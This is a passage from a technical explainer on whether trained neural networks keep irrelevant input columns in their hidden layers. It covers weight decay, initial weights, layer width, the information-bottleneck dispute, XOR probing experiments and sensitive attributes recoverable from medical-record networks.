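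Keeping the signs fixes the problem here. The connection weight method, described in R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, adds up the signed products over all hidden units. For $x_2$ this gives $-0.15 + 0.15 = 0$. In a linear network the sum is $a_j$, the input's exact coefficient in the output. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* also takes contributions directly from the coefficients in the linear case.

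In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested the signed method on simulated data whose true importance ranking they knew. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

The signed method can fail when the hidden units are nonlinear. Two ReLU units with input weights 1 and −1 on $x_2$ and output weights of 1 compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = |x_2|$. The output depends only on $x_2$, but the signed products add up to zero.

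An experiment by Kingston and colleagues points to the opposite error. They generated a time series in which each value depended on noise and the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier. A network with the previous 15 values as inputs and two nonlinear hidden units gave signed sums of about 3.5 to the values 12 and 13 steps back, neither of which appears in the rule. The largest sum for a relevant input was 1.34 in absolute value. They conclude that this network had learned the wrong relationship. But its predictions were almost the same as those of a network that had only the three correct inputs, and so was its error (0.542 against 0.544). The predictions could hardly have stayed so close if each irrelevant input had moved the output by 3.5 per unit. More likely, signed sums greatly overstate the effect of an input that passes through saturated hidden units.

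### Weight decay

Most of the leftover disappears if training also shrinks the weights. Weight decay, a standard addition to training, adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the error. With step size $\eta$, the part of $w_2$ at right angles to $v$, written $r$, then follows

$$r_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,r_t,$$

so it shrinks exponentially. The part along $v$ shrinks too, and $w_2$ approaches zero. The price is a small bias, because the output settles at $\frac{2}{2+\lambda}x_1$ instead of $x_1$.

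The leftover shrinks much more slowly than the prediction error. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the output's distance from its final value halves in about three steps, while the leftover takes about 693 steps to halve. After 50 steps the predictions have settled but 95% of the leftover remains, so stopping training when the error levels off leaves the irrelevant input almost intact.

A least-squares probe can still recover the leftover as it shrinks, because the probe can multiply tiny activations by a large coefficient. In exact arithmetic, its $R^2$ therefore stays at 1 for any finite training time. Only rounding, noise or a penalty on the probe's coefficients can lower it.

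Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, proved a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. In their setting the target depends on a few directions in the input, and weight decay drives the first-layer weights towards those directions. When training uses the exact average gradient, the weights on irrelevant directions obey

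$$\lVert W_\perp^{T}\rVert \le (1 - \tilde\eta\gamma)^T\,\lVert W_\perp^{0}\rVert$$

after $T$ steps, where $\tilde\eta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the step size and the strength of the decay. In the worked network, $W_\perp$ is the whole column $w_2$. With single random examples at each step, the bound on the remaining weight falls more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{d/T}$ for $d$ inputs.

Their proof splits the gradient into two parts:

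$$\nabla_W = (\mathcal{H} + \lambda I)\,W + \mathcal{D}\,U.$$

The rows of $U$ are the relevant directions, so the second part cannot add weight to an irrelevant one. The first part rescales and mixes what is already in $W$, and it reliably removes irrelevant weights only if $\mathcal{H} + \lambda I$ shrinks every direction. For the worked network, $\mathcal{H} = vv^\top$, which is zero in directions perpendicular to $v$. Without weight decay, the irrelevant weight left in those directions therefore stays unchanged, but any positive $\lambda$ shrinks it.

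Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on two inputs, with and without weight decay, using a target that depended on a single direction. The units' weights lined up with that direction only when weight decay was used. The theory is limited for tables because it assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and independent and that the first layer is trained on its own, and it generally needs strong decay.

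### Small starting weights

The leftover can be no larger than the weights it started from. If both columns of $W$ had started at zero, training would have ended at $w_1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $w_2 = 0$, and no hidden unit would have depended on the irrelevant input.

This is close to the setting of Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They propose that in a trained network

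$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^\top.$$

Each diagonal entry on the left side is the squared length of one column's weights, and the matching entry on the right is the output's average squared slope with respect to that column. If the relation held exactly, a column the output ignores would have all its first-layer weights equal to zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the relation on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85 in each layer.

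The worked network doesn't match this result because Radhakrishnan and colleagues handled the starting weights differently. In the worked network, the right side is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but the left side is 0.665 for $x_1$ and 0.135 for $x_2$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing $W^\top W$. Their correlations therefore describe what training added and do not show that a hidden layer has lost what it carried at the start. They also note that nonzero starting weights add a term that breaks the exact proportionality.

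In the worked network, subtracting the starting weights would not be enough to restore the relation between a column's weights and its relevance. Training changed $w_2$ more than $w_1$, by a squared length of 0.845 against 0.245, because it had to cancel a large accidental effect of $x_2$ on the output. The change in a column's weights is a good guide to its relevance only when the starting weights are small.

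### Training both layers, and ReLU

Ordinary training adjusts $v$ as well. The direction $v$ then turns during training, so it can reach parts of $w_2$ that were out of reach before. Even so, the irrelevant input survives in this example. If the steps are very small, the matrix

$$WW^\top - vv^\top$$

stays constant throughout training, because the two terms change at the same rate. For the starting weights above, this matrix has two positive eigenvalues. Adding $vv^\top$ back cannot reduce their number, so $WW^\top$ always has at least two, and the columns $w_1$ and $w_2$ can never become parallel. A linear probe can therefore still separate $x_2$ from $x_1$ exactly, although the trace may become faint.

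With ReLU the protection is weaker. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to hidden unit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = v_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - y)\,x_j\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 for rows on which the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Different units are active on different rows, so a column of $W$ can now move in many directions instead of one, and training may remove some or all of the leftover along the way.

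Training does not guarantee that a ReLU network will discard an irrelevant input. Replace each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the worked network with two ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_i)$, with output weights 1 and −1. The difference within each pair is $h_i$, so the output is still exactly $x_1$ and a linear probe still recovers $x_2$. The error and all its gradients are zero, so gradient descent without weight decay leaves the weights unchanged. This example shows that a ReLU network can keep an irrelevant input, but not how often training produces such a network.

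### Width

Hidden layers also lose columns when they have too few units to hold them all. In a linear network with $d$ independent inputs of equal variance and $m$ hidden units, where $m \le d$ and no unit duplicates a combination of the others, the linear-probe scores obey

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} R^2_j = m.$$

The $R^2$ scores that measure how well each input can be read from the layer always add up to the number of hidden units. With ten inputs and three hidden units, an untrained network therefore gives the inputs an average score of 0.30. After training on $y = x_1$, the relevant input must have a score of 1. That leaves 2 for the nine irrelevant inputs, so their average falls slightly, to 0.22.

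If the layer has at least as many units as the table has columns, random weights almost always preserve every column exactly. A table with a dozen numeric columns feeding a layer of several hundred units easily meets this condition. In the worked network, two hidden units were enough to keep $x_2$, though a single unit would have forced $w_2$ to zero.

Much larger networks show the same dependence on width. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. When the output had more channels than the number of directions in which the input really varied, $R^2$ was close to 1, however deep the layer. When it had fewer, recovery got worse as the shortage grew.

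Spiridonov and colleagues also compared trained layers with random ones, and found that the trained layers preserved more of their input in some architectures and less in others. These experiments reconstruct small patches of images and do not separate relevant from irrelevant content, but they suggest that a layer's shape is a better initial guide to what it retains than whether it has been trained.

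### Finite data

Everything so far assumes unlimited data. With a finite table, two further things can happen, and both affect the predictions.

Noise in the target creates chance correlations with the irrelevant input. If $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, and the table has 400 rows, least squares will typically give $x_2$ a coefficient of around 0.05, positive or negative, so the output depends slightly on $x_2$. The noise does not affect the part of $w_2$ at right angles to $v$, because the gradient for each column is a multiple of $v$ whatever the rows contain.

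The other problem arises when some combination of columns never varies in the training rows. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) analyses linear networks with no hidden layer and finds a "frozen subspace" of weights that gradient descent never changes, which appears when there are fewer rows than weights. Along each direction of the input, the network learns at a speed proportional to the variance of the training data, so a direction with no variance keeps its starting weight. Badger's character encoding must produce some frozen weights, since a symbol that never appears at a given position in the training orders contributes only zeros there.

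Unlike the leftover in the worked network, these frozen weights reach the output. They do no harm on the training rows but distort predictions for new rows that vary in the missing direction. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend small starting weights when data are scarce. *Minnorm training* (2018) instead removes the frozen weights by looking for the smallest weights that fit the data. In its test on deep linear networks, the method eventually matched a network from which the researchers had deleted the frozen weights by hand.

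### The information-bottleneck dispute

According to the information bottleneck theory, training removes irrelevant information from a network's hidden layers. The theory is named after an ideal summary of the input, which keeps what is needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 small networks and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Information about the input rose at first, then fell during a much longer phase in which, they wrote, "the layers lose irrelevant information until convergence". They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples.

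Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and traced the compression mainly to the activation function and the method of measurement. The original experiment used tanh, which limits every activation to between −1 and 1, and estimated information by sorting activations into 30 equal bins. As the weights grew during training, more activations landed in the two end bins, so the measured information fell. Networks using ReLU showed no compression phase. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers kept all 12 bits needed to tell the 4,096 possible inputs apart. Compression also appeared in tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which involves no randomness.

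Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the original claim when they trained a deep linear network on 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew. This happened during fitting, with no separate compression phase, and the total information about the input increased.

The worked network behaves similarly, and it shows what "information" means in such a measurement. Exact activations determine continuous inputs to unlimited precision, which makes the mutual information infinite. To get a finite number, Saxe and colleagues calculated it as if each activation carried random noise of variance 1. With that assumption and normally distributed inputs, the information about $x_2$ in the worked network's hidden layer is

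$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1 + w_2^\top\big(I_3 + w_1w_1^\top\big)^{-1}w_2\right) \text{ bits},$$

where $I_3$ is the identity matrix. The formula for $x_1$ swaps the two columns.

| | Information about $x_1$ | Information about $x_2$ | Linear probe's $R^2$ for $x_2$, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 bits | 0.49 bits | 1 |
| After training | 0.36 bits | 0.08 bits | 1 |
| After training, $W$ multiplied by 10 and $v$ divided by 10 | 2.89 bits | 1.78 bits | 1 |

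Training reduces the information about $x_2$ by more than four fifths if the activations carry noise of a fixed size, and not at all if they are exact. The network in the last row makes the same predictions as the one above it, yet by this measure it holds over 20 times as much information about the irrelevant input. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with a network of two weights. A measured fall in information therefore shows that a column's trace has become small relative to the assumed noise, but a probe may still be able to read it.

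Later work has not produced a general rule. In their review of the dispute, Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2019 study that did find compression in ReLU networks when the task contained irrelevant information, and a survey that found that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* cautiously holds that, in practice, a network will keep some irrelevant information and lose some relevant information.

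### Targets that depend on many columns

Badger explained the presence of irrelevant columns in hidden layers by saying that the model "cannot be sure" which inputs matter when many of them could. A related argument is sound, but it applies to relevant columns. The output depends on the input only through the hidden layers, so the first layer must preserve every direction in which the target ever changes.

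The number of such directions can be smaller than the number of relevant columns. A target equal to the sum of ten columns needs only one hidden number, the sum. Badger's Control 3, which combines four columns through a sine, a product and a division, needs at least four hidden numbers if the network receives the columns as numbers, because no fixed combination of changes to the four columns leaves the target the same on every row. Later layers can carry fewer numbers, and the last layer has to carry only the answer.

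None of this requires a layer to keep a column the target does not depend on. In the worked network, $w_2$ ends at $(-0.15, 0.15, -0.3)$ whether the target is $x_1$, the sum of $x_1$ and twenty other independent columns, or always zero, because its gradient is $a_2v$ in every case. The remaining weights depend on the starting weights and $v$, not on uncertainty about which inputs matter.

When width is limited, a network with more relevant directions encodes irrelevant columns less well, which is the opposite of what Badger's explanation predicts. In a linear network with ten independent inputs, five hidden units and one output for each relevant input, the nine irrelevant inputs have an average $R^2$ of 0.44 when one input is relevant. When four inputs are relevant, the remaining six average 0.17.

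Adding outputs can also erase a leftover directly. If the worked network had three outputs that did not depend on $x_2$, and their output weights were linearly independent, no direction would be at right angles to all three sets of weights, so training would reduce $w_2$ to zero.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give another reason why a network might represent more than a single task needs. They assume that training favours simple functions, and they measure simplicity by how many binary inputs a function must combine at once. They prove that for a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than first recovering the variables behind the data, partly because those variables may include some the task does not use. When enough tasks share the same variables, recovering them once can be simpler overall than computing each answer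 directly.

By that reasoning, a network trained only on Control 1 gains nothing from representing busy couriers or outstanding orders separately. The "cannot be sure" argument has some force when data are few and noisy, because chance correlations can then make the output depend on irrelevant columns. Control 1's data are not like that, so leftover starting weights and the correlation between the courier columns better explain what the network's hidden layers contain.

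## A network with controlled relevant and irrelevant bits

The network in the worked example kept an irrelevant input because removing it would not have lowered the training error. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) looked for the same effect in an ordinary perceptron, using artificial data in which the relationship between each input and the target was set exactly. Individual inputs stayed readable even when the task didn't need them, but a combination of inputs that the network had to compute was readable only when the network relied on it.

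### The easy and the hard feature

Each row has 32 binary columns and a binary target. The first 16 columns carry an "easy" feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a "hard" feature, the XOR of the first two of those 16 columns.

To make a row, Hermann and Lampinen picked the target, then gave each feature a value that matched the target with a set probability, called the feature's predictivity. They drew the 16 bits of each half at random from all the combinations that produce the chosen value. The hard feature's predictivity was fixed at 90%, while the easy feature's ranged from 50% (no relationship) to 100%.

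At 50%, all 16 easy bits are independent of the target. Fourteen of the hard bits are independent of it at every setting. The two XOR bits predict the target only when taken together, like the coin flips in the first section.

The network has hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of zeroing them. Hermann and Lampinen trained it on 256 rows and probed the last hidden layer. To see which feature the network relied on, they tested it on rows where the other feature was unrelated to the target.

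| What the linear probe looked for (chance is 50%) | Untrained network | Trained network that does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | about 75% | well above chance |
| Hard feature | chance | not reliably readable |
| One input bit | not reported | about 80% |

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, provides the missing baseline, a figure of at least 98% for one input bit in an untrained network with the same layer sizes. The 2020 figure for the bits after training is 18 points lower, but this may be because the 2020 probes were weaker, since they reached only 75% on the easy feature before training.

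Training did change how accurately the probe could decode the easy feature. In runs where this feature matched the target 65% of the time, the network learned it first, and the probe's accuracy rose quickly. That accuracy then fell as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance.

### Why a bit survives and an XOR does not

The table compares three hidden layers, each with two units, for two input bits, $X$ and $Y$, whose four combinations are equally likely. The middle columns give the activations for each combination, and the last three give a linear probe's $R^2$.

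| Hidden units | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | $X$ | $Y$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of $X$ and $Y$ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "At least one is 1", "both are 1" | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Only $X$ is 1", "only $Y$ is 1" | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A linear probe on the copies computes $\alpha X + \beta Y + \gamma$. Its outputs for 00 and 11 add up to $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma$, and so do its outputs for 01 and 10, so it cannot give high values to 01 and 10 and low values to 00 and 11. A linear probe on any layer that only mixes the bits linearly has the same limit. Such a layer can preserve $X$ and $Y$, but a linear probe cannot read their XOR from it.

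For that, the layer needs a unit that responds to the two bits jointly. One is enough if the bits are also present, since

$$\mathrm{XOR}(X, Y) = X + Y - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(X + Y - 1).$$

The last two layers in the table compute the XOR perfectly but lose some information about the original bits, because one produces the same activations for 01 and 10, and the other for 00 and 11. In all three layers the $R^2$ scores add up to 2, the number of hidden units. This is the width rule from the previous section, which also applies to combinations of inputs if the quantities being read are uncorrelated. If there are more such quantities than the layer could ever express, the scores add up to at most the number of units.

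The last hidden layer in Hermann and Lampinen's network has 64 units. The 32 bits form 496 pairs, each with an XOR, and when the bits are random, all 528 bits and XORs are uncorrelated. If the layer kept every bit perfectly, only 32 dimensions would remain for the 496 XORs, so their average $R^2$ could be at most 0.065. Random weights don't systematically favour any pair. Training on a target that depends on one pair strengthens the layer's joint response to that pair, and its XOR becomes readable.

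The hidden layer retains the bits, which a linear probe could already read from the table, but it computes the XOR, which no linear probe could read from the table. In Li and colleagues' terms, only the XOR can be learned.

A nonlinear probe could compute the XOR from the two retained bits. Hermann and Lampinen tried this with probes that had 64 hidden units and 2,048 training rows. When the network relied on the easy feature, these probes recovered the hard one only slightly better than linear probes did. The bits may have been too noisy. If a probe recovers each bit 80% of the time and its errors are independent, combining the two answers gives the right XOR only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. The probe also has to learn which two bits to combine.

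### Combinations that become readable without a reward

The formula for XOR suggests an exception to the rule that computed features appear only when the task rewards them. A network that needs to know when both bits are 1 also makes their XOR readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found this in a small network built to compute ANDs. A linear readout could recover both a single input and the XOR of two inputs, but the largest weight was 4 for the single input and about 13 for the XOR. A probe that penalizes large weights will therefore tend to find the input and miss the XOR.

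Layer width also affects what a linear probe can read from an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of quantities, a linear probe can read them to any chosen accuracy from a finite number of random nonlinear features. The number required grows with the number and complexity of the quantities. A much wider layer than Hermann and Lampinen's could therefore make their hard feature readable without any training, so it is worth running the untrained baseline for computed features too.

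Large language models may be a case of both. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, the original poster reports finding readable XORs in a language model, including XORs of properties with no obvious reason to be combined. One participant suggests that they arise by accident, because the model computes property A slightly differently when property B is present. A probe can use this joint response to A and B to read their XOR. Another participant, who tried a similar experiment on a different model, got no more than 75% accuracy on the XOR. That is weak evidence, because a probe that detects only whether at least one property is present is right in three of the four cases.

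The activation function also affects which distinctions a network keeps when its task does not need them. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. They then probed the networks for divisions of the same clusters that the task did not require. The probes could read these divisions well throughout, but training made them easier to read in ReLU networks and harder to read in tanh networks.

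In their explanation, a ReLU unit receives a gradient only from inputs that activate it, so training strengthens any preference it began with, including a preference for one cluster over another in the same class. A tanh unit's gradient is smallest for inputs that already drive it close to its limits, which evens out its response within a class. Hermann and Lampinen used leaky ReLU, which belongs to the family of activation functions that retains more of the input.

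### When two features predict the same target

In the binary data, the network did not always rely on the more reliable feature. When the easy feature matched the target 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the network relied more on the easy one, and the hard one became difficult to read. This reduces accuracy, because the hard feature is right 69% of the time when the two disagree, so a predictor with access to both should always follow the hard one.

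The amount of data may explain part of this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the rule and the data together, and predict that networks move from simple features to complex ones as the data grow. Describing the target takes about 0.72 bits per row with the easy feature, which is right 80% of the time, and 0.47 bits with the hard one, which is right 90% of the time. Over 256 rows the hard feature saves about 65 bits, so by this reasoning the network prefers it only if the XOR rule takes at most 65 bits more to describe than the easy rule. With 4,096 rows the saving would exceed 1,000 bits, and the network might well prefer the hard feature.

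Hermann and Lampinen found similar preferences in networks trained on images. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures of a single object whose shape, texture and colour they varied independently. Each network learned to classify one of the three properties. Probes could read all three from the upper layers of the untrained networks with accuracy well above chance (14.3%). Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

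Training made the target property easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. The same happened with pictures of large letters made up of small ones. Probes on an untrained AlexNet had identified both letters more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. These networks were trained with weight decay, which the previous section described as one way leftover information can shrink.

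Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties match perfectly in the training images, so that either was enough to predict the target. After training, colour was much easier to read from the networks than shape when those two matched, and shape was easier to read than texture. The untrained networks showed the same order. In some layers of AlexNet, the harder-to-read property was even less readable than before training.

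When one property determined the target and a second was only partially correlated with the first, training still suppressed the second, by about the same amount at most levels of correlation. AlexNet enhanced the second property slightly, but only when the two matched 90% of the time.

So when a table has two redundant columns, a low probe score for one does not show that it is uninformative about the target, because the network may have relied on the other. Probing the network before training takes little compute and may indicate which column it will rely on.

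The strength of this preference may depend on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent favour simple features, while Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, leads to richer ones. The binary experiment used plain gradient descent, so training with Adam might have weakened the network's preference for the easy feature. Adam would probably not remove such preferences entirely, since the image networks were trained with it and still neglected one of two perfect predictors.

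### Equally well learned, unequally represented

In those experiments, features competed to predict one target. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed the competition by giving the network a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining 27 bits were noise. After training on 4,096 rows, the network predicted both features perfectly on new rows.

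They measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. This reverses the direction of a probe, because it predicts the activations $h$ from the feature $f$:

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h^{(i)} - \hat{h}(f^{(i)})\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h^{(i)} - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%.

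Such a gap doesn't indicate whether a probe can read the features. If a layer had two units, one equal to three times the easy feature and the other equal to the hard feature, the easy feature would account for 90% of the variation and the hard one for 10%, but a linear probe would still recover both exactly. The gap also doesn't measure how much the output depends on each feature. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with the hard feature and reversed the network's answer about that feature on every row without affecting its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answer did.

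Methods that follow the largest variation in a layer can therefore miss a feature the network depends on. When the researchers kept only the layer's two main directions of variation, the network's accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one dropped to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four directions. Badger's distance plots can miss features in the same way.

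Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variation kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can build an XOR from different intermediate quantities, as in the table of two-unit layers, and a large network may use several of them at once, which spreads the feature over many directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant bits and also trained the hard feature first.

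The bias towards easy features appeared with both tanh and ReLU-type units, and in many transformer and image experiments, but not in all cases. Perceptrons trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. In ResNets trained to report colour, texture and shape, shape accounted for the most variation in the networks' representations, although it was learned last.

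### Networks trained on one mathematical operation

The XOR experiments use unrelated features. In mathematics, a task is often closely related to properties the network isn't asked to predict, so the network might compute some of them on the way to its answer. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tested this with groups, which are sets with an operation for combining two elements, such as adding hours on a clock or doing one rearrangement after another. They trained perceptrons and transformers only to predict the result of the operation.

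Kvinge and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, a subset whose members always combine to give another member. A perceptron's input already identifies each element, which makes membership of any set fairly easy to read, so they used random sets of the same size as a control. Probes generally did substantially better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers.

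Part of that advantage may come from the answer itself. Combining two members of a subgroup always gives a member of that subgroup, so if the result is outside it, at least one input must be too. A probe could therefore rule out that both inputs were in the subgroup, even if the layer encoded only the answer. Random sets don't allow this inference. The results also varied between training runs, and some networks predicted the operation accurately even though the subgroup probe did little better than guessing.

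The networks showed weaker signs of representing that the order of the inputs doesn't matter in clock arithmetic. Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treated the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as special. They suggest that a network is more likely to represent a property that simplifies the task across many inputs, and the identity helps with only a small fraction of input pairs.

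In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to report properties of permutations, such as how many elements stay in place. They varied the number of tasks, included an untrained baseline, and probed the last layer for 16 properties left out of training.

| Properties in training | Average $R^2$ on properties left out |
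|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 0.308 |
| 16 | 0.301 |

The other properties were no easier to read from a network trained on one property than from a network with random weights. Training on eight raised the score by about 0.09, which fits Zhang, Chen and Chen's argument that representing shared variables helps only when enough tasks use them. The gain is modest, and Meng and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so each task also got less training as the number of tasks grew.

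On a similar set of tasks with whole numbers, the transformers' average rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. The perceptrons, which are closer to the networks people usually train on tables, showed no such trend.

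## Patient records: age, sex and ethnicity in networks that were not given them

In most of the experiments so far, probes looked for information that was in the network's input. With medical records, researchers delete a patient's age, sex or ethnicity from the table before training, yet a probe can still find it in the hidden layers because the remaining columns correlate with it. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from blood tests. Healthy men and women have different normal ranges, and some blood conditions, such as sickle cell disease, occur mainly in particular ethnic groups.

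Deleting the column makes the raw-input baseline informative, because a high score from a hidden layer may only reflect information about the patient in the other columns.

### Age in the Heritage Health records

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) used the medical records of over 55,000 patients from the Heritage Health dataset. They removed age and converted the remaining data to 112 binary columns. They then trained a perceptron with hidden layers of 128 and 32 units to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of mortality risk, was above zero. It was right for 84.3% of test patients, compared with 66.3% for always guessing the more common outcome.

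Song and Shmatikov then trained a second network to predict the patient's age group from the 32 activations of the last hidden layer. It chose the right one of nine groups 32.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the largest group. They call it "overlearning" when a network learns to recognise attributes that are not part of its task.

They describe such attributes as statistically unrelated to the target, but that is only roughly true here. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.149 between age group and target, the highest of the six datasets for which they report it. The hidden layer has to represent the target, so someone reading that layer could learn something about age from the target alone.

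Cramér's V limits how much. Let $q$ be the share of patients with an index above zero and $p_k$ the share in age group $k$. If age and target were independent, a share $p_kq$ of all patients would be in group $k$ and have an index above zero. Let $d_k$ be the amount by which the actual share exceeds this. For a target with two values,

$$V^2 = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}\sum_k \frac{d_k^2}{p_k}.$$

A reader that knows only the target can do no better than guess one age group, $i$, for patients with an index above zero and another, $j$, for the rest. Compared with always guessing the largest group, it gains at most

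$$d_i - d_j \le V\sqrt{q(1-q)(p_i + p_j)}.$$

No age group holds more than 16% of patients, so knowing the target could raise the reader's accuracy by at most $0.149\sqrt{0.223 \times 0.32} \approx 0.04$. That would take it from 16% to about 20%, well below 32.5%.

This limit applies to the true yes-or-no outcome, but the hidden layer also determines the network's predicted probability, which is more detailed and may be more closely related to age. For example, two patients may both have an index above zero, while the network gives the older one a much higher probability of this. Inferring age from the predicted probability alone would test this relationship, but Song and Shmatikov do not report doing so.

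Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on Twitter messages in which every combination of target and attribute was equally common, so knowing the target did not help predict the attribute. A classifier trained on the internal representation of a sentiment network still predicted the author's race, as estimated from location and vocabulary, with 64.5% accuracy. Chance was 50%, and a network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9%.

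### Reusing the trained layers

Song and Shmatikov also tested whether training a network on one task helps it learn to predict the sensitive attribute. They took the trained network, attached a new output and continued training it to predict the attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as in the original training. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch on the same data. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the reused network was than the new one.

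| Size of the new dataset | Health records (age) | Faces (identity) | Tweets (author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.57 | 7.01 | 12.99 |
| 4% | 0.22 | 15.07 | 10.87 |
| 6% | −1.21 | 7.02 | 10.51 |
| 8% | −0.99 | 11.80 | 9.57 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 9.43 | 7.30 |

The reused networks outperformed those trained from scratch in all 30 comparisons on images and text, but did worse in three of the five on health records, where the average difference was −0.44 points. The paper's claim that reused networks "always outperform" is therefore wrong for the health records. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so the safest reading is that the trained layers gave no advantage on these records.

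Training on the Charlson index probably had little to add because each column in the health table is already a yes-or-no fact about the patient. The first hidden layer has 128 units for 112 columns, so even random weights could preserve nearly all of them. A network for images or text, by contrast, has to learn useful features before it can do much with its input, and those features also help with other tasks.

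The health network probably retained information about age that was already easy to predict from its input columns. If so, "overlearning" is a misleading name for the result. Models trained to predict age from the raw columns and from an untrained network's activations would help settle this, but Song and Shmatikov report neither baseline.

One of their image experiments also suggests that a network can encode an attribute that was of no use in training. They trained networks to predict gender using faces of a single race, so telling races apart could not have reduced the training error. They then tried to predict race from the hidden layer, using faces of four races. Accuracy was 61% to 62%, almost the same as for a network trained on all the races (62.2%) and well above guessing (42.5%).

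### Blood tests and vital signs

Rohanian and colleagues report a raw-input baseline. They trained a perceptron on records from Oxford University Hospitals to predict the result of a COVID-19 test from 23 blood measurements and seven vital signs. These 30 columns do not include the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

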